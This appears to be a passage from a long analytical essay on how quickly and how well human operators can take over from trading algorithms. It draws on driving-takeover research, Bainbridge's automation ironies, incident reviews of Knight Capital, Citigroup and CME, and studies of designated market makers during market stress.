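Some takeovers take much longer than average, and Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. If trading desks are similar, a firm that plans around its average takeover time will often be late, most often in difficult cases.

Simulators may not be a good guide to real roads, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may already have been watching the road and, if so, had less to catch up on than someone who had been reading.

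A takeover also continues after the driver first moves the steering wheel. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people short animated clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the final scene. Their accuracy in placing the other cars stopped improving once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. People can therefore start to steer well before they understand the traffic. A trader could likewise read the current price in a second but need much longer to judge whether selling is speeding up or running out.

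This gap helps explain why researchers recommend much more time than drivers take to respond. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in an earlier version of their review, list recommended time limits of 5 to 15 seconds, mostly from experiments with average takeover times of 2 to 3.5 seconds. The takeover buffer, as they call it, is the time available minus the time taken, and it can be negative. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars gave warnings only about half a second before drifting out of their lanes. For a driver who needs 2.72 seconds, the buffer is about minus 2.2 seconds.

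Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers more warning improves outcomes up to a point and then worsens them, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. A trading firm that sets its alarms to sound at the first sign of trouble could have the same problem.

These driving experiments set only a loose bound on how long a trading takeover takes. A driver resumes one familiar task, with one vehicle, and can see the road directly. A trader sees the market only through data that may be wrong, and must judge whether the data are right before deciding what to do. The trader may also have to value hundreds of securities and ask for permission. A trading takeover should therefore normally take longer than a few seconds, but the driving data can't show how much longer. The driving times aren't a strict minimum either, because a trader who only has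 to press a button to cancel all orders might respond faster than the average driver.

### What a person can do in the time available

The following table sets human times against market times.

| Time | Human or market | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 milliseconds | Market | Orders for the SPY fund respond to a futures price in Chicago (2010) |
| 413 milliseconds | Market | Average duration of the events that Golub and colleagues studied |
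| 650 milliseconds | Human | A chess grandmaster recognises checkmate |
| 2.72 seconds | Human | The average driver in an experiment takes over |
| 7 to 12 seconds | Human | An observer learns the positions of surrounding cars |
| 38 seconds | Market | The pound falls 9% (2016) |
| About 4.5 minutes | Market | The steep part of the E-mini's fall (2010) |
| 2 to 30 minutes | Human and machine | Firms that stopped trading sterling return (2016) |

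A person can do nothing useful in less than a second unless they have prepared it. The important decisions are therefore the ones the firm made beforehand: the limits on price, order size and loss, and the rules for when a program may return by itself. A hurried reaction can do harm. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost completely reversed after a single trade, so someone who sold in response to the fall would often have been reacting to a price that no longer existed. But about 30% had recovered by less than a fifth after 100 trades, so an operator who arrives afterwards may still have to work out which price is right.

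An operator can switch off a runaway program or authorise the restart of a stopped one in a few seconds to a few minutes. If the operator trusts the data, a restart is usually better than trading by hand, because the program can quote hundreds of securities while a person quotes five. The operator can limit the risk by restarting the program with smaller sizes and wider spreads. If the program or its data are suspect, the operator can instead trade by hand in a few securities chosen in advance for their importance to the firm or its customers.

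Traders who are slower than the machines can still help during a flash crash. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found that slow traders supplied liquidity during flash crashes and profited from the low prices, while high-frequency traders consumed liquidity. "Slow" here means slower than a high-frequency firm, so many of these traders may have used computers too, but they did not need to react within microseconds to buy at a good price.

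Over minutes to hours, people can do things that a quoting program normally can't. They can telephone other dealers to find out what a security is worth, negotiate a large trade privately, find another hedge, or ask an exchange to cancel trades at absurd prices. They can also call off trading. When the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares in March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, according to Golub and colleagues. Nobody could have intervened in that time, but the shares were withdrawn from trading indefinitely later that day.

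## Why operators are often unready

A reliable automatic system gives its operators little practice at replacing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits and argued that automation can make the operator's job harder instead of removing it. The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance. Operators keep the rest, including the abnormal cases.
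2. Manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use.
3. Good decisions depend on a running picture of what the process is doing, which people build up by controlling it.
4. People cannot watch closely for rare events for long.
5. A takeover usually happens when something has gone wrong, so it needs more skill than normal operation.

An operator therefore takes over at the hardest moment, with less practice and less information than someone who had been in control all along.

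Operators get less practice at taking over as systems become more reliable. Suppose a trading program needs a takeover four times a year and 12 operators share the shifts equally. Each operator handles one takeover every three years on average. If engineers halve the number of failures, that becomes one every six years. For this reason, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

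An operator who is out of practice also has trouble interpreting how the system responds to their actions. Experienced plant operators change a setting with few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced ones overshoot and correct themselves repeatedly, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last action. Similarly, a trader who sells by hand for the first time in a year and sees the price fall cannot easily tell whether their own sale caused it.

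Plant operators who controlled a process by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A trading operator who needed even 15 minutes to understand the market when the steepest part of the E-mini's fall began on 6 May 2010 would have missed most of the crash.

Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. High-frequency trading was at a similar stage in 2010. Clark noted that many of the firms were in Chicago and employed former floor traders. But lost skill was probably not the main limit on human intervention in the crash that May, because even a skilled trader can quote only a few securities by hand.

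The argument also fits trading less well because a trading firm can usually stop quoting at little cost to itself, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for any process that is simple and cheap to shut down. An automatic stop followed by an unhurried check suits such a firm, but is much less suitable for investors who need to sell at once.

### Watching, alarms and false alarms

The fourth step relies on vigilance studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened, and the main US trading session lasts six and a half hours.

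Firms use alarms instead, but an alarm can fail without anyone noticing. In May 2021, Citigroup's London trading firm began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's penalty decision, *Final Notice* (2024), traced this to a software bug that had disabled the check for duplicate orders. That check was also supposed to trigger the alarm, so Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and by the time Citigroup cancelled the original order at 14:45, its system had generated 1,066,493 smaller ones from it. Generating that many at 600 a second takes almost half an hour, so the fault had probably gone unnoticed for about 12 minutes.

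Too many alarms cause a different problem. Suppose one order in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and a check flags 99% of the mistaken orders but also 1% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 orders, the check flags about 101, and only one of them is mistaken, so a trader who dismisses every warning without reading it will be right 99% of the time.

Experiments on people who supervise automatic systems have had mixed results. Bainbridge describes one by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when they controlled a single thing, but better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer help made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself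 had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

These experiments are old and none involved trading, but they suggest that an overloaded operator should not take every task back from the machine. This is another reason to prefer a cautious restart to quoting by hand.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The details below come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

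Knight stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the part that counted how many shares an order had bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new software to replace the old code but missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so some orders that reached the eighth server started the old code. That code kept sending out small orders because it could no longer detect that the customer's order was complete.

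Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff that identified the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

In the first 45 minutes of trading, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The firm lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

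Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but they could not quickly work out where it had come from because the account also held shares from other sources. The monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit, produced no automatic alerts, and fell behind when volume was high.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step. If the affected orders were split equally among the eight servers, the share going through faulty code rose from one-eighth to 100%.

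This fits part of Bainbridge's argument. The staff had no clear picture of what the program was doing, and their repair then changed the symptoms they were trying to explain. However, disconnecting the router took no special skill. A rule letting anyone on the team disconnect it before understanding the fault would probably have saved more money than years of practice at diagnosis.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

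On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares and instead created an order worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account.

A tool that traders used to work out such baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars, and each unit was worth more than $7,600. The trader checked the order's value, but a data feed was also down and the system had substituted a price of minus one, so the value box showed −58,000,000. That looked right to the trader, although other boxes on the screen showed the correct total.

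At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens, which takes more than three minutes at five seconds a screen. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. One of them concerned the size of the whole basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, gave no figure. A final box did show the total, which was still about $196 billion after automatic blocks had removed part of the order, and the trader clicked "OK".

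Traders had reason to regard the pop-up as routine. The PRA found that, after a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that usually dealt with outside clients' orders. In about six seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and it did not escalate them. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks, checked the news to find out why, and answered clients' questions. They did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

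Citigroup had another team watching for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out nearly all the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking in a different system that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the order reaching the market. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

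At Citigroup, detection took more than ten minutes and the rest of the response took about three and a half. Staff at Knight noticed the problem almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis and repair. Better alarms would therefore have helped mainly Citigroup, and a better procedure for disconnecting would have helped mainly Knight.

### A repair by hand with half the picture

In both cases the operators had to stop a program, so the cases are weak evidence of how well they could have replaced one. The PRA also describes a smaller Citigroup incident that is closer to a manual takeover.

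In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from a competing bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff on the desk that handled rejected orders saw the purchase, split it in two by hand and got the first part, for two million shares, into the closing auction just in time. They saw the rejected sale only after the auction had ended.

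The purchase alone pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The trader had not told the desk that the two orders belonged together. The desk's software did not link them or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through the alerts in sequence.

This is good evidence for the third step of Bainbridge's argument. The staff reacted quickly and knew how to split an order, but they lacked the up-to-date understanding of the situation that would have shown them why the order existed. If they had done nothing, the client would have had to wait, but the price would not have moved.

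### Who is on duty and what they may decide

Several of these incidents happened when few people were at work. Citigroup's mistyped order came on a public holiday in Britain, and during the sterling crash of 2016 some of the staff on duty had little experience of the currency. It is hard to tell how much staffing mattered, because order books are also thinner at such times. At Citigroup, though, the handover was ordinary and the covering desk was staffed, but the people there were not used to this kind of alert.

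Some operators want to take over. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Merely watching a machine deprived operators of the confidence and status they got from their skill.

An operator who is willing to intervene may still need permission. When Citigroup's system was sending 600 orders a second in 2021, the IT team asked a trading desk for approval before cancelling the order. It is unclear how much of the 18 minutes this took. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute wait for approval would have cost about $50 million.

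Giving operators too much freedom also carries risks. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum order size on an automatic quoting system about 985 times without the approval that the firm's rules required. They did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit and so could have increased a loss. A firm can avoid much of this conflict by letting anyone on duty stop a program or lower a limit, while requiring approval to raise one.

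Restarting a program is harder to delegate, partly because of blame. An operator who restarts a program and loses $5 million has to explain the decision, but usually would not have to explain forgoing $5 million of profit by staying out. Some sterling traders in 2016 worried that regulators might later question trades at extreme prices, and that worry would make operators more cautious. But there is little direct evidence that fear of personal liability delays operators. The penalties against Knight and Citigroup fell on the firms, although US rules require a broker's chief executive to certify its market-access controls every year.

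### The backup that CME did not use

Exchanges face a similar decision when their main systems fail. On Thanksgiving evening, 27 November 2025, CME emailed clients at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time to say that it had halted its markets. The cooling system had failed at the data centre near Chicago that houses its trading computers. CME had a backup site near New York but decided against switching to it because its information suggested that the outage would be brief, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The outage lasted about ten hours, through most of the European morning of 28 November.

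CME had some warning. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne, which runs the data centre, first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November. That was more than 16 hours before CME's email. CyrusOne later said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CME added that the data centre's first repair attempts had made the problem worse. Knight's first repair attempts had also made its problem worse in 2012.

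Waiting was a reasonable choice if the forecast was sound. If a switch to the backup takes three hours and staff expect a repair within one, they should wait. But if the repair still seems an hour away two hours later, by the same reasoning they should wait again, and they may never switch.

A deadline set in advance solves this problem. If staff wait as long as a switch would take, then switch if the system is still down, the outage lasts at most twice as long as it would have under the best choice. With a three-hour switch, a repair that arrives after two hours ends the outage at two hours, the shortest possible. If the repair would have taken ten hours, the outage lasts six, compared with three for an immediate switch and ten for waiting.

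The three-hour figure is invented, and the rule covers only lost time. Switching has other risks, and even a rehearsal can go wrong. In October 2011, Knight held a weekend test of its disaster recovery. The SEC found that on Monday morning a Knight desk mistakenly used leftover test data to generate automatic quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. CME's decision may also have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. If the cooling had returned after 20 minutes, few people would have asked why CME had not moved its markets to New York.

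Traders around the world also had to work out what had happened during the outage. One oil trader in Singapore thought the first alert was a hoax because prices were still arriving, and a trader in London suspected his own Wi-Fi. Doherty and colleagues reported that when trading resumed, some market makers held back until they were sure the problem was fixed, so an exchange can restart its computers well before liquidity returns.

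CME had two more major outages, on 27 January and 25 February 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026). CME Group (2026) announced that clients have been able to test a disaster-recovery site in Dallas since June. Testing should make switching to it less risky, but someone will still have to decide when to switch.

### Whether people made fewer mistakes before

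Automation also removes many human errors. Clark notes that losses from mistakes were routine on trading floors. In 2002 a trader at Bear Stearns entered an order to sell $4 billion of shares instead of $4 million, and more than $600 million of stock changed hands before anyone noticed. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley trader overlooked a built-in multiplier of 1,000 and placed an order for $10.8 billion instead of $10.8 million. The bank bought $875 million of shares before it cancelled the rest.

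The Citigroup case also supports this reply. A person made the mistake and dismissed the warnings, while automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the order by value. A stricter automatic limit would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of a basket since 2013, but nobody had introduced such a limit in London.

Both arguments can be right, because automation changes the kind of error as well as the number. Suppose a manual desk makes 200 mistakes a year that cost $50,000 each, for a total of $10 million. An automated desk has one failure every 20 years that costs $100 million, which averages $5 million a year, or half the manual desk's losses. But its operators are less ready for that failure than the manual traders are for their next mistake. This lack of readiness does little to justify a return to manual trading, but it is a good reason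 not to rely on human intervention as a safeguard until the firm has tested it.

### What would show that operators are ready

Written procedures and certificates are weak evidence that operators are ready. Five months before Knight collapsed, its chief executive signed the certificate that the market access rule requires. The certificate mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and neither the chief executive nor the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements noticed the error.

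Equipment tests are better, but they leave out the human decision to switch to a backup. In *Operational Resilience*, CME Group describes testing whether its systems can recover within their target times. In November 2025, the backup's recovery time made no difference because nobody gave the order to switch.

The most direct evidence would be takeover times from realistic drills. A firm could stop a program in a simulated market without warning the operator, and measure how long the operator takes to disconnect it, restart it or enter useful quotes. It should give more weight to the slowest times than to the average. The drill should include finding the manager who must approve the restart. It should also cover every system an order passes through, since the PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems only one at a time. Some drills should take place at night and on public holidays,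 with whoever is on duty.

The scenarios should also be new to the operators. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. An operator who has memorised the procedure for a lost data feed may still not know what to do when the feed works but the prices are wrong.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a team is ready. A team that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing ten drills in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 30 successes in a row. At one drill every three months, that would take more than seven years, and many of the operators would have left by then.

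Regular practice could provide evidence sooner. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A trading firm could have each trader quote a few securities by hand, in small sizes, and compare the results with the program's. This would show how many securities a trader can handle, though only in calm markets. A firm should be more careful about making its live programs fail on purpose, because operators who see a system fail too often stop trusting it and may switch it off when they should leave it running.

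## Whether human market makers help when machines withdraw

Preparing operators is worth the cost only if their presence makes the market more liquid, and the same applies to giving firms a duty to trade. Nobody can observe one security at the same moment both with and without the person or the duty, so the best evidence comes from accidents and rules that removed or changed one of them for reasons unrelated to the state of the market.

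### Why simple comparisons mislead

Human traders usually get the hardest cases, so comparing their average spreads with those of programs can understate how much they help. Suppose a firm's program quotes 90 calm stocks with a spread of two cents, while a trader takes over the ten most troubled stocks and quotes them at 30 cents. The program would have quoted those ten at 40 cents, so the trader has cut their spread by a quarter, even though the trader's average spread is 15 times the program's.

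The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a study of the turbulent morning of 24 August 2015, notes that the NYSE's opening includes a manual element, particularly on volatile days, while Nasdaq opens electronically. Comparing manual openings with electronic ones therefore has a similar problem, because it partly means comparing volatile mornings with calmer ones.

Comparisons of the NYSE and Nasdaq also differ in the stocks they include. After the sell-off of early 2020, the NYSE advertised that the average spread on its stocks had been 46% smaller than on Nasdaq's. *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets*, by Nasdaq's economists in Markets Media, reported the opposite, with spreads on large Nasdaq stocks up to 25% smaller than on large NYSE stocks. The two exchanges compete for listings. The NYSE counted all companies worth more than $500 million, while Nasdaq counted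 only members of the S&P 500.

The choice of which stocks to compare can matter a great deal. On one morning in July 2015, according to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016), the average spread on Nasdaq-listed stocks was more than six times that on NYSE-listed stocks. Among large companies, Nasdaq's average spread was only 25% wider. Nasdaq lists far more small companies, which tend to have wide spreads wherever they list.

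Selection bias can also make market makers look more helpful than they are. Venkataraman and Waisburd found in *The Value of the Designated Market Maker* that share prices rose by nearly 5% around the announcement that a stock would get a designated market maker. But the companies had chosen to hire one, and those with the most to gain were the most likely to do so.

### Judgement, duty and privilege

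People in this debate tend to confuse a person's judgement, a firm's duty to quote, and the privileges that compensate the firm for that duty, such as fee rebates. A designated market maker on the NYSE has all three, although programs produce most of its quotes. A floor broker, who executes clients' orders on the NYSE's trading floor, uses judgement and has privileges in the closing auction, but has no duty to quote. In Paris, designated market makers have duties and privileges, but the exchange requires their orders to be electronic.

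The main studies therefore test different things:

| Setting | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE floor closure, March 2020 | Floor brokers could not trade, and market makers' staff worked remotely | Market makers' duties and programs |
| NYSE outage, July 2015 | All trading on the NYSE stopped, including designated market makers' quotes | Trading on other exchanges |
| NYSE volume threshold | Duty and rebate rose together | People and programs |
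| Sudden price falls in Paris, 2013 | Market conditions | Duties and privileges, apart from a revision in June |

### The empty trading floor

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. About 80% of its volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). Designated market makers kept working remotely, but the exchange's chief operating officer regretted that there was no longer a human market maker on the floor who could step in for the algorithm (quoted in Flanagan, *Trading Loses 'Color'*, 2020).

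Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks with control stocks before and after the closure:

effect = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (control after − control before)

For example, if spreads rose from 10 to 18 basis points on the NYSE and from 12 to 18 in the control group, the estimated effect would be 8 − 6 = 2 basis points. Subtracting the control group's change removes any effect of the pandemic that was common to both groups.

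Spreads and pricing errors both rose for NYSE stocks relative to the control group. UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*, a summary from Roesch's university, reports that pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, so an error of 10 cents would grow to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents. Roesch gives two reasons: people on the floor pass on information that electronic trading does not carry, and clients can give a broker some discretion in handling an order.

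This is fairly good evidence that people on the floor were useful in a stressed market, but the effect on pricing errors was small. The method also works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The floor closed just as a historic fall in share prices turned into a rebound, and NYSE and Nasdaq companies may have recovered differently.

The same closure seems to have improved the closing auction, which sets the day's final price. Floor brokers normally have almost exclusive access to the auction in its last ten minutes, when other traders can no longer freely enter or change orders. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that the volume already matched at 3:55 p.m. rose from 56% to 84% of the final total after the brokers left. The gap between the price indicated at 3:55 and the final price narrowed by about 31%. Both changes are relative to Nasdaq, and both disappeared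 when the floor reopened in May.

The results can be reconciled if brokers' information helps during the day but their late access to the auction discourages everyone else. Hu and Murphy suggest that this access may partly subsidise firms that have both floor operations and a duty to quote. In that case, investors at the close pay for the privilege, while the benefit appears in narrower spreads earlier in the day. But an early abstract of the floor study, reprinted by Interactive Brokers, reported that the closure did the most harm in the opening and closing auctions, so the results for the close may actually conflict.

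In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) study the NYSE's automation between 2003 and 2012 and argue that its mixture of people and algorithms made the exchange more resilient during the 2010 crash. Their evidence is qualitative and covers one exchange in one crash. The NYSE also slowed trading in falling shares, so it is hard to separate the effect of people from the effect of the extra time.

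### When an exchange goes down

In the week of 6 July 2015, technical faults stopped trading on two US exchanges on different days, while all the others stayed open. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) uses these halts to compare the effects of losing voluntary and designated market makers. Liquidity fell across the whole market when the NYSE, which had designated market makers, stopped trading, but did not change when the exchange with only voluntary market makers stopped.

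The first exchange was probably EDGX, which was down for 30 minutes on 6 July, as Themis Trading's *The Glitch, The Glitch, Oh The Itch* (2015) recounts. The NYSE's outage lasted from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. on 8 July. SEC staff measured average spreads and depth at the best prices shortly before and after it began:

| | NYSE-listed stocks | Nasdaq-listed stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread | 18.3 to 26.9 basis points (up 47%) | 117 to 119 basis points (up 1.7%) |
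| Average depth | $87,659 to $69,712 (down 20%) | $38,368 to $37,120 (down 3%) |

The spread cost of buying $10,000 of an average NYSE stock and immediately selling it rose from about $18 to $27. Spreads widened most for small companies, by 51%, while depth fell mainly for large ones. This makes sense because the NYSE was often the only exchange offering the best price in rarely traded stocks, whereas large stocks lost only one of several exchanges offering it.

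The outage could have widened spreads even if market makers had no duty to quote, because traders lost access to the NYSE itself. Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2018), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, point out that the NYSE is the listing exchange for these stocks and a traditional centre for setting their prices. Some traders also keep their computers next to its servers. Clark-Joseph and colleagues partly answer this objection by finding that spreads widened more in stocks where designated market makers had previously done a larger share of the trading. But those market makers may have been most active in stocks that depended heavily on the NYSE for other reasons.

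The outage also reveals little about human judgement, because the fault stopped people and programs together. The market did not crash during the outage; trading in NYSE-listed stocks moved to other exchanges, and the day's total volume was normal.

### What a slightly stronger duty does

The NYSE's rules provide a cleaner test. Designated market makers must quote at the best price for 15% of the day, instead of 10%, in stocks that averaged fewer than one million shares traded a day in the previous month. In the period that Bessembinder and colleagues studied, market makers also earned a larger rebate in these stocks, $3.50 instead of $3.00 per 1,000 shares supplied. A stock that averages 990,000 shares is otherwise much like one that averages 1,010,000, so a sudden difference in liquidity at the threshold probably comes from the market makers' contract terms.

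The sample was 756 stocks that crossed the threshold between September 2009 and December 2013. With the stronger contract, spreads were narrower, depth was greater and more customers traded at prices better than the best quotes. False thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 million shares produced no significant effects.

Most of the improvement appeared on other exchanges, and the NYSE lost market share. Bessembinder and colleagues attribute this to market makers being able to sell unwanted shares more easily. A market maker that buys 500 shares on Nasdaq can quote a better price if it expects to find a buyer on the NYSE. One firm's presence therefore encourages others to quote, the reverse of the chain reaction in the ten-firm example.

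The test cannot separate the effect of market makers' duties from the effect of their pay, because both change at the same threshold. It also measures ordinary months, not crashes. *Do Designated Market Makers Facilitate Price Informativeness?*, which uses a similar method, found that the effects of designated market makers were stronger when uncertainty was high, capital was tight and the market was falling. That is encouraging, but the study is about how well prices reflect company earnings, not whether sellers can find a buyer in a crash.

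### Designated market makers in 148 sudden falls

The most detailed evidence on behaviour during actual falls comes from Paris. In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used 2013 data on 37 large French stocks. The exchange had labelled each order by whether the trader was acting as a designated market maker, for its own account or for a client.

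They identified falls by comparing the trend in a price with its volatility:

T = √(h/K) × (trend / volatility)

Here h is the length of the period used to measure the trend, and K is a constant that depends on how much weight recent price changes get. In a simplified example, 25 price changes of 0.1% each, in random directions, typically add up to about 0.5% (0.1% × √25). If all 25 changes are downward, they add up to 2.5%, five times as much. Bellia and colleagues calculated T every second and counted a fall when T dropped below about −4.9.

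This method catches steady slides that a search for large jumps would miss. On 25 June 2013, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes. Their largest ten-second drop that day was only 0.25%, and it came about an hour before the slide. A search based on the largest ten-second moves, like the one Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues used in 2018, found only 26% of the 148 falls.

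The average fall was 1.35% over nine and a half minutes. Most affected one stock or a few, but 14 stocks fell together on 17 April and 13 on 3 September. Bellia and colleagues divided each fall into three equal stages and measured each group's purchases minus its sales. The table gives the statistically clear differences from each group's usual trading, in standard deviations per ten seconds. A plus sign means net buying, and a dash means no clear difference.

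| Group | Isolated falls: early, middle, late | Falls in many stocks: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| Banks as designated market makers | +0.29, +0.18, +0.23 | –, –, −0.37 |
| Specialist high-frequency firms as designated market makers | –, –, – | –, −0.13, – |
| Banks' high-frequency trading for themselves | −0.15, –, – | −0.16, −0.35, – |
| Slower traders | –, –, – | +0.18, +0.47, +0.54 |

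In isolated falls, the banks' market-making desks bought throughout, as their role requires. When many stocks fell together, the desks joined the selling near the end of the fall, and many of their sales were market orders that used up other traders' bids. Slower traders bought instead. As prices recovered from isolated falls, slower traders bought and the specialist market makers sold slightly. In the recovery from the wider falls, neither group of market makers was clearly a net buyer or seller, though the banks' market orders were still mostly sales.

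The banks had good reason to behave like this, because as market makers they lost an average of €2,800 in each isolated fall and roughly broke even in the wider ones. The rebate for supplying liquidity, about €25 per fall, would have had to be more than 100 times larger to cover the loss. Much of the selling was also informed, since most of the price drop was permanent. But prices overshot by an average of 0.78% in the wider falls, compared with 0.33% in isolated ones, so investors who sold near the bottom got a worse price than the news justified.

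These results differ from Kirilenko and colleagues' finding that high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded as E-mini prices fell in 2010. Bellia and colleagues applied the same kind of model to their 148 falls and found that designated market makers changed their behaviour when many stocks fell, but not when one did. Both studies may be right, because the earlier one covered one crash in one futures contract and did not single out firms with a duty to quote. It is therefore a poor basis for predicting what market makers with duties in many shares will do.

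The Paris evidence has a similar weakness. All 27 of the wider falls come from two days, so they are much closer to two observations than to 27. The study also pools the two days, even though the exchange revised the duties between them. The pattern is more believable because the 2018 work also found that high-frequency firms took liquidity when several stocks moved at once.

Bellia and colleagues also looked at moments of extreme selling without a sudden fall. Slower traders bought much more at those moments, while designated market makers often sold. This suggests that the market depends mainly on investors who are willing to own the shares but have no duty to buy them.

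### The argument over stronger duties

The case for stronger duties is that without them firms supply too little liquidity in a crisis, because others bear most of the harm when they withdraw. The NYSE threshold suggests that even a small change in a firm's duties and pay can improve liquidity well beyond that firm. Bessembinder and colleagues also cite research on Stockholm, where designated market makers substantially improved liquidity for a direct fee averaging only about $3,000 a month.

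The main objection is that firms can meet a duty to quote without being useful. In Paris in 2013, designated market makers had to quote on both sides for 95% of the day, at any price. The remaining 5% of an eight-and-a-half-hour session is about 25 minutes, so a firm could stop quoting for two average falls and still comply. The minimum size at the best price was €5,000, while net selling in an average fall was about €1.3 million. A quote of that size would absorb 0.4% of the selling unless the firm kept replacing it.

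A tougher rule could require market makers to quote a minimum size and a maximum spread while prices are falling. But a firm forced to buy €10 million of shares that then drop 10% loses €1 million, and a few such losses could ruin it. So duties usually allow exceptions, as the NYSE's does with the phrase "reasonably practicable". A broad exception removes the duty when it is most needed, but narrowing it may drive firms out of the role.

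Someone also has to pay for market makers' duties, even on quiet days. Rebates come out of trading fees, and auction privileges impose costs on other investors. The Bank of England's *The role of designated market makers* described exchanges weakening these duties while European regulators were writing them into new rules.

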